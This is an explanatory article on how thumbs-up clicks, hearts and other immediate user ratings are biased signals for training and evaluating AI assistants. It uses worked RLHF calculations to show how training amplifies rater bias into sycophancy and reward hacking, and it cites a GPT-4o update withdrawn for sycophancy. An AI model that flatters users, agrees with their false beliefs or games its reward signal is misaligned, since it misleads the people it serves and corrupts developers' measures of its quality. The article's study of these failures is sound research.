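# Immediate user self-report as a biased signal for training and evaluating AI assistants

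## What users report after a chat and how it is used

The companies behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train and evaluate them partly on immediate self-report, meaning what a user says or clicks about a reply or a chat during it or straight after it. A thumbs-up is the most familiar form. Such reports are quick and cheap to collect, but they differ from the durable outcome, which is how the user fares days, weeks or years later in symptoms, skills, decisions or relationships.

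In an invented but ordinary case, a woman writes to an assistant late one evening that her manager criticised her in front of her team and that she expects to lose her job. The assistant replies that her hurt makes complete sense, that the manager behaved badly and that she deserves a quiet night. She feels calmer and clicks the thumbs-up under the reply. A week later she has not spoken to the manager, still sleeps badly and still expects to lose her job.

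Her click was honest, since the reply did soothe her. The company recorded a success and didn't ask her again. This doesn't prove the reply was bad, because she might have had the same week after any reply. To find out, someone would have to compare how similar users who received different replies were doing later.

### The instruments

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside a reply are one of the most common ways to collect reactions in live products, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on training language models with human judgments. When a user clicks one, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training in general, according to its policy in *How your data is used to improve model performance*. When a user clicks one in Claude, Anthropic, which makes Claude, stores the whole related conversation for up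 to five years.

Some products offer emoji instead. Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive one, and that the hearts are concentrated in chats about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. People often use them to end a conversation warmly.

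In a side-by-side choice, the user sees two replies to the same message and picks one. Arena, a public website for comparing models, also lets users declare a tie. Other versions ask how strongly the user prefers one reply, on a five- or eight-point scale, though developers commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training on it. Lambert reproduces a pair of replies from two test versions of ChatGPT that are so similar in content that it is hard to say what a choice between them would mean.

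A star rating, usually from one to five, scores one thing, such as a single reply or, in an app store, the whole product. Surveys after a chat vary more. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sometimes see the question "How is Claude doing this session?" Anthropic's *Data usage* calls this a simple satisfaction metric, separate from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and rules out training on the answers. Researchers tend to ask for more. After a chat with the counselling bot for smokers in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers* (2025), participants gave three words for the bot, said what they would change, and said whether the conversation had helped them realise anything about their smoking. The most frequent words were "understanding" (24 times), "helpful" (22) and "friendly" (19). The most common complaint, "repetitive",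 came up six times.

Developers also record behaviour that involves no statement, such as whether the user continues the chat, asks for the reply again or comes back the next day. Any reaction recorded in a live product is called a user signal. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a project to make chat models more engaging, trained models to predict a range of these signals. It used only two of the predictors to select training examples, one for continuing the chat and one for the thumbs-up, because they performed most reliably.

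### Users and paid annotators

Much of the human feedback in AI training comes from annotators, paid workers who compare replies under written instructions and never had the problem under discussion. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that set the pattern for later assistants, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. They acknowledged that the resulting model followed the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly these contractors and the researchers themselves. Annotation has since become an industry. Lambert puts a smaller data contract at about $500,000, and a typical one runs for about six weeks.

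An annotator judging the reply to the woman with the angry manager would have the advantages of not being comforted by it and having time to check facts, but would know nothing about her office beyond what she typed. Han and colleagues argue that annotators' priorities often differ from those of everyday users, and they present hearts from real users as a remedy. Relying on real users creates a different problem, because they are judging replies about themselves.

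This matters for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. A mild example is blaming a user's manager after hearing only the upset user's account. Because of this risk, Lambert raises an open question, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies. Separating the two roles is awkward in a long conversation, which has to continue in real time. An outside judge would also miss the lasting outcome, since they read the reply that day and don't learn how the rest of the user's week went.

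### How ratings change an assistant

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers take a language model that has learned from a huge body of text and first train it on examples of good replies. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this.

1. The model writes several replies to the same prompt.
2. People rank the replies or choose the better one. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts.
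3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which replies people will prefer. It turns any reply into a single score.
4. The assistant writes replies to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring replies become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Engineers call the assistant's way of choosing replies its policy, so this step is the policy update.

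In the fourth step, the reward model scores the replies in place of the raters, and no person reads them. The model applies whatever pattern it learned from the raters' choices, sensible or not, to every reply.

Clicks from live products can replace the annotators' rankings in the second step. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would receive a heart, and combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, converts its users' interactions into reward signals and reports producing a new version of its model every five hours. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) write in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of Claude conversations, that human feedback still has a central role, although developers now also train on other material, including synthetic data generated from written principles.

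### Ratings as evidence

Companies also use ratings to decide whether to release a finished model. They usually run an A/B test, which gives random groups of users different versions and compares their reactions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the reactions the company compares include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o had looked good in such a test, but OpenAI withdrew it for sycophancy within days of release.

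Random assignment makes an A/B test strong evidence that one version causes more thumbs-up than another, but not that the version with more thumbs-up is better. Using the same signal for both training and evaluation adds another problem. Han and colleagues use their heart predictor as a reward in training and also recommend it, alongside other checks, for blocking releases that would lower the rate of hearts. If hearts reward the wrong thing, training will push the assistant towards it and the result will pass this check, so only the other checks can catch the fault.

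People also use ratings to support claims that a product benefits its users. The ratings then serve as a surrogate measure, a quick substitute for a slower outcome that matters more. The three questions the smokers answered were about the bot, the conversation and their own insight. Their answers can help make the bot less repetitive, but a researcher has to measure separately whether the participants smoke less some months later.

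### What one thumbs-up may reflect

The woman's click might reflect the quality of the reply, meaning its accuracy and its fit to her problem. Users can judge some of this well, particularly when they can test an answer on the spot, but even then they report a perception. In *Reading Between the Lines*, a study of a coding assistant inside Google, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) point out that a programmer may be frustrated by a correct reply they do not understand, or satisfied with a plausible one that contains a subtle mistake. Relatedly, the heart predictor at Meta was poor at separating factual replies from non-factual ones.

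The click might instead reflect how she felt at that moment. Relief is a real benefit, and it may be the only one for someone who just wanted company at eleven at night, but it can fade by morning.

Politeness may also bias what users report. Research on surveys and experiments describes two relevant effects. Demand characteristics are cues that suggest what answer the person asking hopes to hear, and so shift people's answers. Social desirability is the tendency to give answers that make oneself look good or considerate. A smoker who has just spent time with a friendly bot, and is then asked by the bot's makers whether it helped, is exposed to both. Nam and colleagues build on a 1990s theory, Computers Are Social Actors, which holds that people apply social norms to computers without noticing. Experiments are needed to measure how much politeness affects a rating clicked in private, as opposed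 to an answer given to a researcher.

Finally, the click can reflect the durable outcome only as the user's forecast, because that outcome has not happened yet. A programmer whose code now runs has solid grounds for a forecast, while the woman had very little basis for one.

A single thumbs-up or thumbs-down doesn't show the mix of factors behind it, so clicks need careful interpretation, but they are still useful. In OpenAI's experience, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Nam and colleagues found 32 turns in which a programmer had both clicked a thumb and written a next message with a clearly positive or negative tone. The rating and the tone tended to agree more than expected by chance.

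### Noise and bias

Some of the error in ratings is noise, which is as likely to push a rating up as down. A user's finger may slip, or they may be in a bad mood for reasons unrelated to the chat. Suppose an assistant deserves 3.5 stars and each rating misses by about one star in a random direction. The average of 100 ratings will typically be off by about a tenth of a star, and the average of 10,000 by about a hundredth. The errors largely cancel, so the typical error of the average shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of ratings.

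Bias is error in a consistent direction. If politeness adds half a star to every rating, a true average of 3.5 comes out near 4.0, and collecting 10,000 ratings instead of 100 only brings the result closer to 4.0. A company with hundreds of millions of users can average out most random noise, but not bias. The distinction matters even more in training, because a reward model can learn a consistent bias as if it were part of what people want.

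### Who answers

Even when every answer is sincere, feedback can be biased if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Users usually give no feedback. Nam and colleagues followed 372 programmers for nine weeks, over about 36,000 turns of conversation. The programmers clicked a thumb rating on roughly 200 of those turns, or 0.6%, and the researchers attributed this to a lack of motivation to interrupt their work.

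Suppose users have 1,000 chats and are satisfied with 700 of them. They click thumbs-up after 3% of the satisfying chats and thumbs-down after 1% of the rest. The company receives 21 thumbs-up and 3 thumbs-down, so its dashboard shows 87.5% positive feedback, although users were satisfied with only 70% of the chats.

The true odds of satisfaction are 7 to 3. Satisfied users are three times as likely to click, so the odds among the clicks are three times as high, or 7 to 1. The overall click rate does not affect this result. With a million chats, the company would count 21,000 thumbs-up and 3,000 thumbs-down, which is still 87.5% positive, while the margin of error would fall from roughly 13 percentage points to less than half a point.

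A company that only wants to know which of two versions is better may hope that the distortion affects both equally. *Ask More, Hear Less* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), a study of online reviews, proves that if the odds of a positive review rise by the same factor for every product, the ranking of the products stays correct, although the differences shrink among products that score above one half. The ranking can be wrong when a change to the product also changes who responds. The following invented figures assume 10,000 chats with each version.

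| Version | Satisfied chats | Satisfied users who click | Dissatisfied users who click | Thumbs up / down | Positive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7,000 | 3% | 1% | 210 / 30 | 87.5% |
| Better answers | 7,500 | 3% | 1% | 225 / 25 | 90.0% |
| Same answers, warmer tone | 7,000 | 4% | 1% | 280 / 30 | 90.3% |
| Original, if unhappy users click more | 7,000 | 1% | 3% | 70 / 90 | 43.8% |

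The version with better answers satisfies users in 500 more chats, which raises the dashboard score by 2.5 points. The warmer version raises the score more without satisfying any additional users, because it prompts a few more of the already satisfied users to click.

Nobody outside the companies knows how often satisfied and dissatisfied users click a rating, and the resulting bias need not favour praise. In Sharma and colleagues' sample of 563,612 Claude interactions that users rated thumbs up or down between October 2024 and November 2025, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. They caution that these users chose whether to rate and may have rated mainly the notably good and notably bad interactions. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) found much less favourable opinions of Claude in app store reviews. Claude had the lowest average rating of the several AI apps compared, 3.19 stars,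 and 47.7% of Claude's 5,037 reviews were negative. The two groups of people differ, and a store review can be about the price or the app itself, so neither figure can be used to correct the other.

The feedback users write during a chat is more often negative than positive. In the Google data, about 7% of turns had a negative tone and 1% a positive one. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages and explains that satisfied users often just end the conversation. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found praise similarly rare in two public collections of chats. Dissatisfied users have a practical reason to write again, because they want a better answer.

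The way a company asks for reviews can also change the share that are positive. In October 2019 Steam, a large video game store, began inviting players to review a game after about three hours of play. Chen and colleagues compared reviews written just before and just after the three-hour mark, using 21.6 million reviews of 315 games. Once the invitations began, reviews just past the mark became 4.25 times as numerous as those just short of it, and the jump in the positive share at that point grew by 6.6 percentage points. A few extra minutes of play are very unlikely to explain that increase. The invitations brought in players who would not otherwise have written a review, and these players were more satisfied on the whole. These numbers may not carry over to chatbots, but approval of an assistant could rise in the same way if it started asking for ratings at a new moment, even if its replies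 stayed the same.

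## How training magnifies a small bias in ratings

Biased ratings mislead people who read them on a dashboard. Training on those ratings changes how the assistant behaves, and the change can be much larger than the bias in the ratings.

### From choices to scores

Suppose a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and adds that they think it can. One reply agrees, while another explains that muscle may shrink but does not become fat. Developers show such pairs to raters and then have to turn the raters' choices into scores.

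The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it in this form:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two replies to it, r(x, A) is the score of reply A, and exp is the exponential function. The left side is the probability that a rater picks A. Only the gap between the scores matters, since adding five points to both changes nothing. Writing P for that probability and rearranging gives the gap as the natural logarithm of the odds:

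r(x, A) − r(x, B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

If raters pick the agreeing reply 60% of the time, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the gap is ln(1.5), about 0.405. An even split gives a gap of zero. Developers adjust the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula. With enough comparisons and a flexible enough model, the gap for the 60/40 pair settles at about 0.405.

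### From scores to a new model

Developers then train the assistant to earn high scores, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. The penalty keeps the assistant close to the kind of reply on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing into a few high-scoring replies. The training goal is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new, old)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures the drift. It is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the replies that the new model writes, and it is zero if nothing has changed. The number β (beta) is the price of drift. A low β means that developers let the assistant move a long way in pursuit of reward. The best possible model under this goal has an exact formula:

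new(y | x) = old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here old(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives reply y to prompt x, new(y | x) is that probability after training, and Z(x) is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies each reply's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reply's score.

With only two replies, Z(x) cancels out and the new odds of agreeing are the old odds times exp(gap / β). Say the starting model agrees with the muscle mistake 30% of the time, so its odds are 3 to 7, or 0.429. With the same raters throughout, training at a β of 1 multiplies the odds by 1.5, and the assistant agrees 39% of the time. At a β of 0.5, the factor is 1.5 squared, or 2.25, and it agrees 49% of the time. At a β of 0.1, the factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and it agrees 96% of the time. The table repeats the calculation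 for other groups of raters, always starting from 30%.

| Raters who prefer the agreeing reply | Agreement at β = 1 | At β = 0.5 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 22% | 16% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 55% | 34% | 39% | 76% |
| 60% | 39% | 49% | 96% |

So the trained assistant doesn't reproduce the raters' 60/40 split. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that with no penalty, the assistant would give only the majority's choice. The paper proposes a different penalty that would make the assistant's replies match the split. This proposal is meant for questions of opinion. On the muscle question, an assistant that matched the split exactly would still be wrong 60% of the time.

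The effect of β depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. If developers train in rounds, each starting from the last model and using the same reward, then k rounds at β have the same optimum as one run at β/k, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Ten rounds at a β of 1 would therefore take the assistant to 96%. This equivalence applies only to the optimum, though. In the paper's experiments, training in rounds achieved about the reward-model score that the equivalence predicts, but a significantly higher true reward than a single run at a low β.

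Rafailov and colleagues' method, which many developers now use, trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Its optimum is the same as that of training with a reward model, so in theory a bias in the comparisons has the same effect.

### When training increases agreement

A real assistant can agree or correct in thousands of ways, some much better written than others, so the direction of the change is harder to see than in a two-reply example. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the exact condition. (The muscle question is one of their test prompts.)

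Take every reply the starting model might give to a prompt that contains a false belief, and sort the replies into agreeing and correcting. For each one, compute exp(r / β), the factor from the formula above. Let M(agree) and M(correct) be the average factors in the two groups, with likelier replies counting for more. Training to the optimum raises the rate of agreement if, and only if, M(agree) is larger than M(correct). If the starting model agrees with probability p, the change is

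p × (1 − p) × [M(agree) − M(correct)] / Z

In the worked example, with β at 1 and the correcting reply scored at zero, the averages are 1.5 and 1, and Z is 1.15. The change is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 / 1.15, or about 9 percentage points, from 30% to 39%.

The term p × (1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model almost never agrees. Shapira and colleagues infer that a model confident in its own knowledge is largely safe from amplification, but this holds only if the pressure is moderate. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) computed the optimum for a real language model answering trivia questions after a user had stated a belief in a wrong answer. They limited the model to two options, the correct answer and the user's, and the starting model was wrong only 3.1% of the time. The reward came from the same model acting as a judge, told to reward agreement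 with the user. At a β of 0.25 (they write it as its inverse, 4), the error rate rose to 37.7%. Because they built in the bias on purpose, this figure illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how biased human raters are.

Because the factor is exponential, a few very high scores can outweigh many ordinary ones. Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1, while nine in ten correcting replies score 0 and the tenth is so clear and kind that it scores 3. Agreeing replies have the higher average score, 1 against 0.3. At a β of 2, the share of agreeing replies rises from 30% to 34%. At a β of 0.5, it falls from 30% to 7%, because the corrections that score 3 gain far more weight than any other reply. The reverse can also happen if raters score a few flattering replies far higher than any correction.

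The condition is simpler under weak pressure, meaning a high β. The factor exp(r / β) is then roughly 1 + r / β, so the condition depends on the mean reward gap, which is the average score of agreeing replies minus that of correcting ones. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, this gap equals their average log-odds of choosing an agreeing reply over a correcting one.

Training can reduce agreement even when raters prefer it in most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies are tactful and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is crude flattery and wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall. But the log-odds of winning are 0.405 for the tactful replies and −4.6 for the crude ones, so the weighted average is slightly below zero and weak training would reduce agreement. Shapira and colleagues show that when raters' choices don't fit the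 Bradley-Terry model, even the sign of the average log-odds can be misleading, unless the bias is large compared with the reward model's error.

They also tested the prediction. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. Agreeing replies scored higher on average on 30–40% of the prompts. They then had a model write N replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-N. Increasing N led to more sycophancy on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher, and less on the others. One weakness is that the agreeing and correcting replies came from opposite instructions, so the difference in scores may partly reflect an encouraging tone.

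Best-of-N sampling can also magnify a gap of any size, because it uses only the ranking of the replies. If every agreeing reply scored slightly higher than every correcting one, and a model agreed 30% of the time, best-of-eight would select an agreeing reply 94% of the time, because that is how often at least one of the eight would agree.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a false belief. They prove that the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above the starting model's level is β × ln(M(agree) / M(correct)), or zero if that number is negative. This penalty otherwise changes the trained model as little as possible. In the worked example, the penalty is 0.405, exactly the size of the gap, and agreement stays at 30%. The method does not reduce sycophancy that the starting model already had.

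The correction depends on knowing which prompts contain a false belief and on detecting agreement reliably, and both are difficult. People often imply a view without stating it, a neutral reply can be hard to distinguish from mild endorsement, and training may produce replies that agree without being detected. Setting a separate penalty for each prompt would also be impractical at scale, and the simpler option, one penalty for all prompts, controls agreement only on average. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction, although they cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. It is also hard to see how the correction would apply to the woman whose manager criticised her, because nobody outside her office can say whether her account is false.

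### Why more ratings from the same raters do not help

Shapira and colleagues assume an unlimited supply of ratings when they trace the reward gap back to the raters, so a shortage of data doesn't cause the gap. As with star ratings, more comparisons reduce noise but not bias. Chance might hide the bias in a small sample, but a larger sample makes the company more certain of the gap of 0.405, and training then acts on it more consistently.

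In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stressful working conditions may bias ratings by pushing many paid annotators' choices in the same direction. They offer this as a hypothesis to test and have not measured such a shift. Shared conditions can also make annotators' errors correlated, so each extra rating adds less information. With a correlation of 0.01 between any two of 10,000 ratings, their average is about as precise as the average of 99 independent ratings.

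Having someone other than the user rate the replies might reduce the bias. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because someone who holds a false belief tends to prefer the reply that shares it. A user's thumbs-up always comes from the person who wrote the prompt. An automated judge could replace human raters, but its instructions can contain the same bias. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that when written scoring rules express support as validation, deference or reluctance to correct, training can amplify them into measurable agreement with the user.

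Accurate labels can help too, if developers collect enough of them on wrong answers. Dandapanthula and colleagues replaced their biased judge's score with the truth on a sample of answers. After 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers, the optimum was still wrong more than 33% of the time. About 97% of those labels were for correct answers, where there was no agreement to penalise. When they chose answers so that about half were wrong, 256 labels reduced the error to 2.1%, below the starting model's 3.1%. This method works for trivia because the correct answers are known, but on the evening of a chat nobody can label how the user will be doing next week.

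### When a rating can stand in for an outcome

A company might tolerate some bias if its users' ratings still predicted how they fared later. Medical researchers have long faced the same question of whether an early measure predicts a later outcome. They often rely on surrogate measures, such as blood tests, because waiting for patients to fall ill or die can take years.

In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion: a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. In practice this requires the surrogate to capture the whole relationship between the two. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* breaks the criterion into four conditions:

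- The treatment affects the true outcome.
- The treatment affects the surrogate.
- The true outcome depends on the surrogate.
- Once researchers know the surrogate, knowing the treatment tells them nothing more about the true outcome.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. For a new version of an assistant, it requires that users who give it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down later fare the same, on average, as users who gave the old version the same rating. A warmer tone that earns thumbs-up without solving users' problems violates this condition. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the standard very high and probably unrealistic. A surrogate can also meet it for one treatment and fail it for another. For example, a programmer's thumbs-up might be a fair guide to whether a change to the assistant made the code it writes work better, but a poor guide to the effect of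 making the assistant more complimentary.

*Criteria for surrogate end points* (2007) describes the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and the surrogate improves the true outcome, yet the treatment makes the true outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts a well-known case from medicine. Irregular heartbeats are associated with cardiac deaths, and regulators approved a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats. Follow-up trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

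In a hypothetical example of how this could happen with an assistant, a company randomly assigns 2,000 upset users to two versions, persuades all of them to rate the chat, and checks a week later whether they are doing better.

| | Original | More soothing |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 500 | 700 |
| Better a week later, among thumbs-up | 350 (70%) | 350 (50%) |
| Better a week later, among thumbs-down | 150 (30%) | 60 (20%) |
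| Better a week later, all users | 500 (50%) | 410 (41%) |

Within each version, users who clicked thumbs-up did much better than those who clicked thumbs-down. An analyst with figures only from the original version would predict from 700 thumbs-up that 58% of users were better a week later. The actual figure is 41%, because the soothing version left some people content enough to click thumbs-up but less inclined to deal with their problem.

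*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) explains that the danger would remain even if the correlation were stronger or feeling better were proven to cause people to do better. Calm may help the woman sleep, while the same reply persuades her that there is no point in speaking to her manager. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox: better surrogate values go with better outcomes, the treatment improves the surrogate, and among people with the same surrogate value, those who received the treatment do better. The soothing version meets the first two and fails the third. A company can't check the third from ratings alone, since it concerns what happens to users later under both versions.

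Biased ratings are a harder problem in training than in a drug trial, because the training algorithm shifts the assistant towards whatever scores well. Raising the score in a way that doesn't serve its purpose is called reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) studies scores that correlate with the true goal on the starting model's behaviour. It defines reward hacking as optimising such a score in a way that leaves the true result worse than it was before training.

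A last invented case shows that training on ratings can reduce benefit even when the two are strongly correlated at the start. The starting model gives good advice 60% of the time (rating 1, benefit 1), useless advice 39% of the time (rating 0, benefit 0) and harmful flattery 1% of the time (rating 2, benefit −1). The correlation between rating and benefit across its replies is 0.83, and the average benefit is 0.59. Training at a β of 1 mostly replaces useless advice with good advice, and the average benefit rises to 0.74. At a β of 0.2, flattery makes up 71% of replies and the average benefit falls to −0.42. A check of the starting model's ratings would have looked reassuring because only 1% of its replies were harmful flattery.

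### The size and sign of the bias

These formulas predict how a given bias will change behaviour, but they can't be used to find the bias itself. The 60% in the worked example is made up. If raters preferred corrections, the same training would make an assistant less sycophantic, as the 40% row of the first table shows. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations fail, likewise interprets Shapira and colleagues' result as showing that the direction of the change depends on the comparison data, not that RLHF always increases sycophancy.

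Later training has sometimes reduced sycophantic agreement. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) found that it fell about tenfold between Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which share the same base model but differ in the training that followed. The comparison can't show whether different ratings, a different penalty or some other change in the training caused the drop.

The bias probably also varies with the question and with what the rater knows. A programmer who has just seen the code crash has good reason to prefer a correction, and someone who rates a reply after learning its consequences (hindsight feedback) might too. Researchers have to estimate the size and direction of the bias from real comparisons, such as those in preference datasets, and an estimate from paid annotators may not hold for users rating replies about their own lives.

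## Experiments on politeness and the wish to please the asker

A polite thumbs-up looks the same as a sincere one, so a company can't tell from its click records how many of its ratings are polite. Researchers can get closer to an answer with experiments in which they keep the product the same, vary who asks about it or what people believe the asker hopes to hear, and compare the ratings.

### The good subject

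*On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes the great trouble Orne had, while studying hypnosis, in finding a task that people who were not hypnotised would refuse or soon abandon. One candidate was adding neighbouring numbers on a stack of about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions per sheet. The experimenter took away the participant's watch, promised to return eventually and left, but gave up waiting after five and a half hours. In a harsher version, a card told participants to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next. People still tended to carry on for hours, and afterwards said they had taken the task for something like a test of endurance.

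Orne concluded that volunteers want to be a "good subject", someone whose behaviour helps the study succeed, and that they look for signs of what the researcher hopes to find. He called these signs, taken together, the demand characteristics. They include campus rumours, the recruitment message, the laboratory and the procedure. Anyone who takes the same test before and after a treatment can guess that the researcher expects a change. Users who are surveyed about their mood before and after a chat can make the same guess.

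The demonstrations were informal, with three or four people in each group, and they concern obedience to instructions rather than biased opinions. Orne also mentions an earlier experiment in which the predicted effect appeared only in participants who could state the hypothesis. That fits his theory, although some of them may have worked out the hypothesis from their own behaviour. He suspected that hints influence participants most when they are not too obvious. A student who sees exactly what the researcher wants may "lean over backwards to be honest" and err in the opposite direction.

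### A computer that asked about itself

Reeves and Nass (1996) wrote that if one of them phoned a reader to ask about their book, the reader would probably say it was fine, but might be less positive if somebody else asked. They claimed that people are polite to computers in the same way.

The evidence came from an experiment first reported in 1994. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are People Polite to Computers?*, describe it in full, along with a second experiment that repeated the comparison with computers that used a voice instead of text. Each had 30 participants. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, later repeated the procedure and sets it out step by step. (CASA is short for the Computers Are Social Actors theory.)

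The participants were Stanford undergraduates who used computers daily. A desktop computer showed each of them 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. They believed the computer was choosing facts to suit their knowledge, but everyone saw the same 20. They then took a 12-question test, and the computer told all of them that they had answered the same eight questions correctly. After each question it also displayed praise for its own teaching, such as "this computer performed extremely well".

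Finally, the students rated, on 21 items, how well adjectives such as "helpful", "competent" and "warm" described the lesson and the scoring. Ten students answered on the computer that had taught them, ten on an identical computer in another room and ten on paper. Heyselaar gives the original averages as 5.6 out of 10 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one. Nass and colleagues also found significantly higher ratings on the same computer than on paper, and the second experiment produced the same pattern.

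Nass and colleagues inferred politeness because the lesson, the marks and the questions were identical, so the difference had to come from where the students answered. The computer's praise of itself made it clear which answer was polite. The designers had also removed most of what might make the text version seem human, so it had no face or voice, never called itself "I" and did not use the student's name. They also predicted that white lies would vary less than honest opinions, and the typical spread of answers to an item was smaller on the same computer, at 2.0 points against 2.5.

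The students may have been polite to the programmer rather than the computer. Chiasson (2004), in *The Effects of the Media Equation on Children*, gives Nass and Reeves's reply. Participants said that they had not thought about a programmer, and in studies with two computers, they responded to each machine separately while believing that the same person had programmed both. The second point is more persuasive because Orne had warned of a "pact of ignorance", in which neither the participant nor the experimenter wants to discover that the participant guessed too much. Another possible explanation is that the students became less enthusiastic in the time it took to walk to the next room.

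The more serious weakness is the sample size. With ten people in each group, a difference is statistically significant only if it is very large, above about 0.9 standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings spread around their average.) Significant results from studies this small therefore tend to exaggerate the true effect. The gap of 1.1 points was about 1.5 standard deviations, and the reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.8 points.

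### Later tests on computers, phones and robots

Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022 with 132 people from a Dutch university's participant pool, leaving out the paper version. The average rating was 5.7 whether people answered on the same computer or the other one, and the spread of answers did not differ either. These results rule out anything close to the original effect, but a politeness effect of up to about 0.3 standard deviations would still fit the data.

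Heyselaar's explanation is that people treat a technology socially only while it is new. Few homes had internet access in the early 1990s, and a computer that commented on a student's performance was new even to someone who wrote emails every day. But Heyselaar also raises the possibility that participants today assume all computers share data and so were equally polite on both machines.

This second explanation matters for AI assistants, which run on a company's servers. The encyclopedia article *Computers are social actors* describes a 2011 study by Hong and Sundar in which people using cloud services judged the provider rather than the machine in front of them. Someone rating a chat might therefore want to be kind to the company, or to the character they talked to, whichever device they answer on.

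Before Heyselaar's study, the effect had already failed to appear on smaller devices. Goldstein, Alsiö and Werdenhoff (2002), in *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply*, asked 25 people to carry out seven tasks on a handheld organiser or an early smartphone. When the device was present during the evaluation, participants listed fewer likes and more dislikes, the opposite of politeness. Their attitudes depended much more on how well they had done on the tasks. The result is tentative because the sample was small, but it suggests that people stop being polite to a product that has just frustrated them. Chiasson found little sign of politeness or other social effects in children, who responded so positively to every version of the software that politeness had little room to raise their ratings.

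A German experiment found no clear evidence that people rate a robot more kindly when it asks for the rating itself, even though its body and gestures might seem to make politeness more likely. In the experiment, 107 students chatted with a humanoid robot for about a minute and a half, then rated it by answering questions from the same robot, a different robot or a tablet. Its average likability was 3.05 out of 5 when it asked the questions itself, 2.78 when the other robot asked and 3.09 when the tablet asked. Neither of the last two scores differed significantly from the first. The study was too small to exclude a modest effect, and a pleasant 90-second chat about pets and favourite colours may have given the students nothing to be tactful about. *One size fits all?*, which used a different task, found that people acted less considerately towards robots than towards humans.

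Unlike the 1990s tutor, current assistants say "I", apologise, sympathise and remember what the user said earlier, which could make users more polite to them. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* repeated an older experiment on chatbots that write in a conversational, human style. The style still increased people's sense of dealing with a social being, although the effects were generally smaller than before. The experiment measured impressions of the chatbot and a brand, not whether people inflate a rating when the chatbot itself asks for one.

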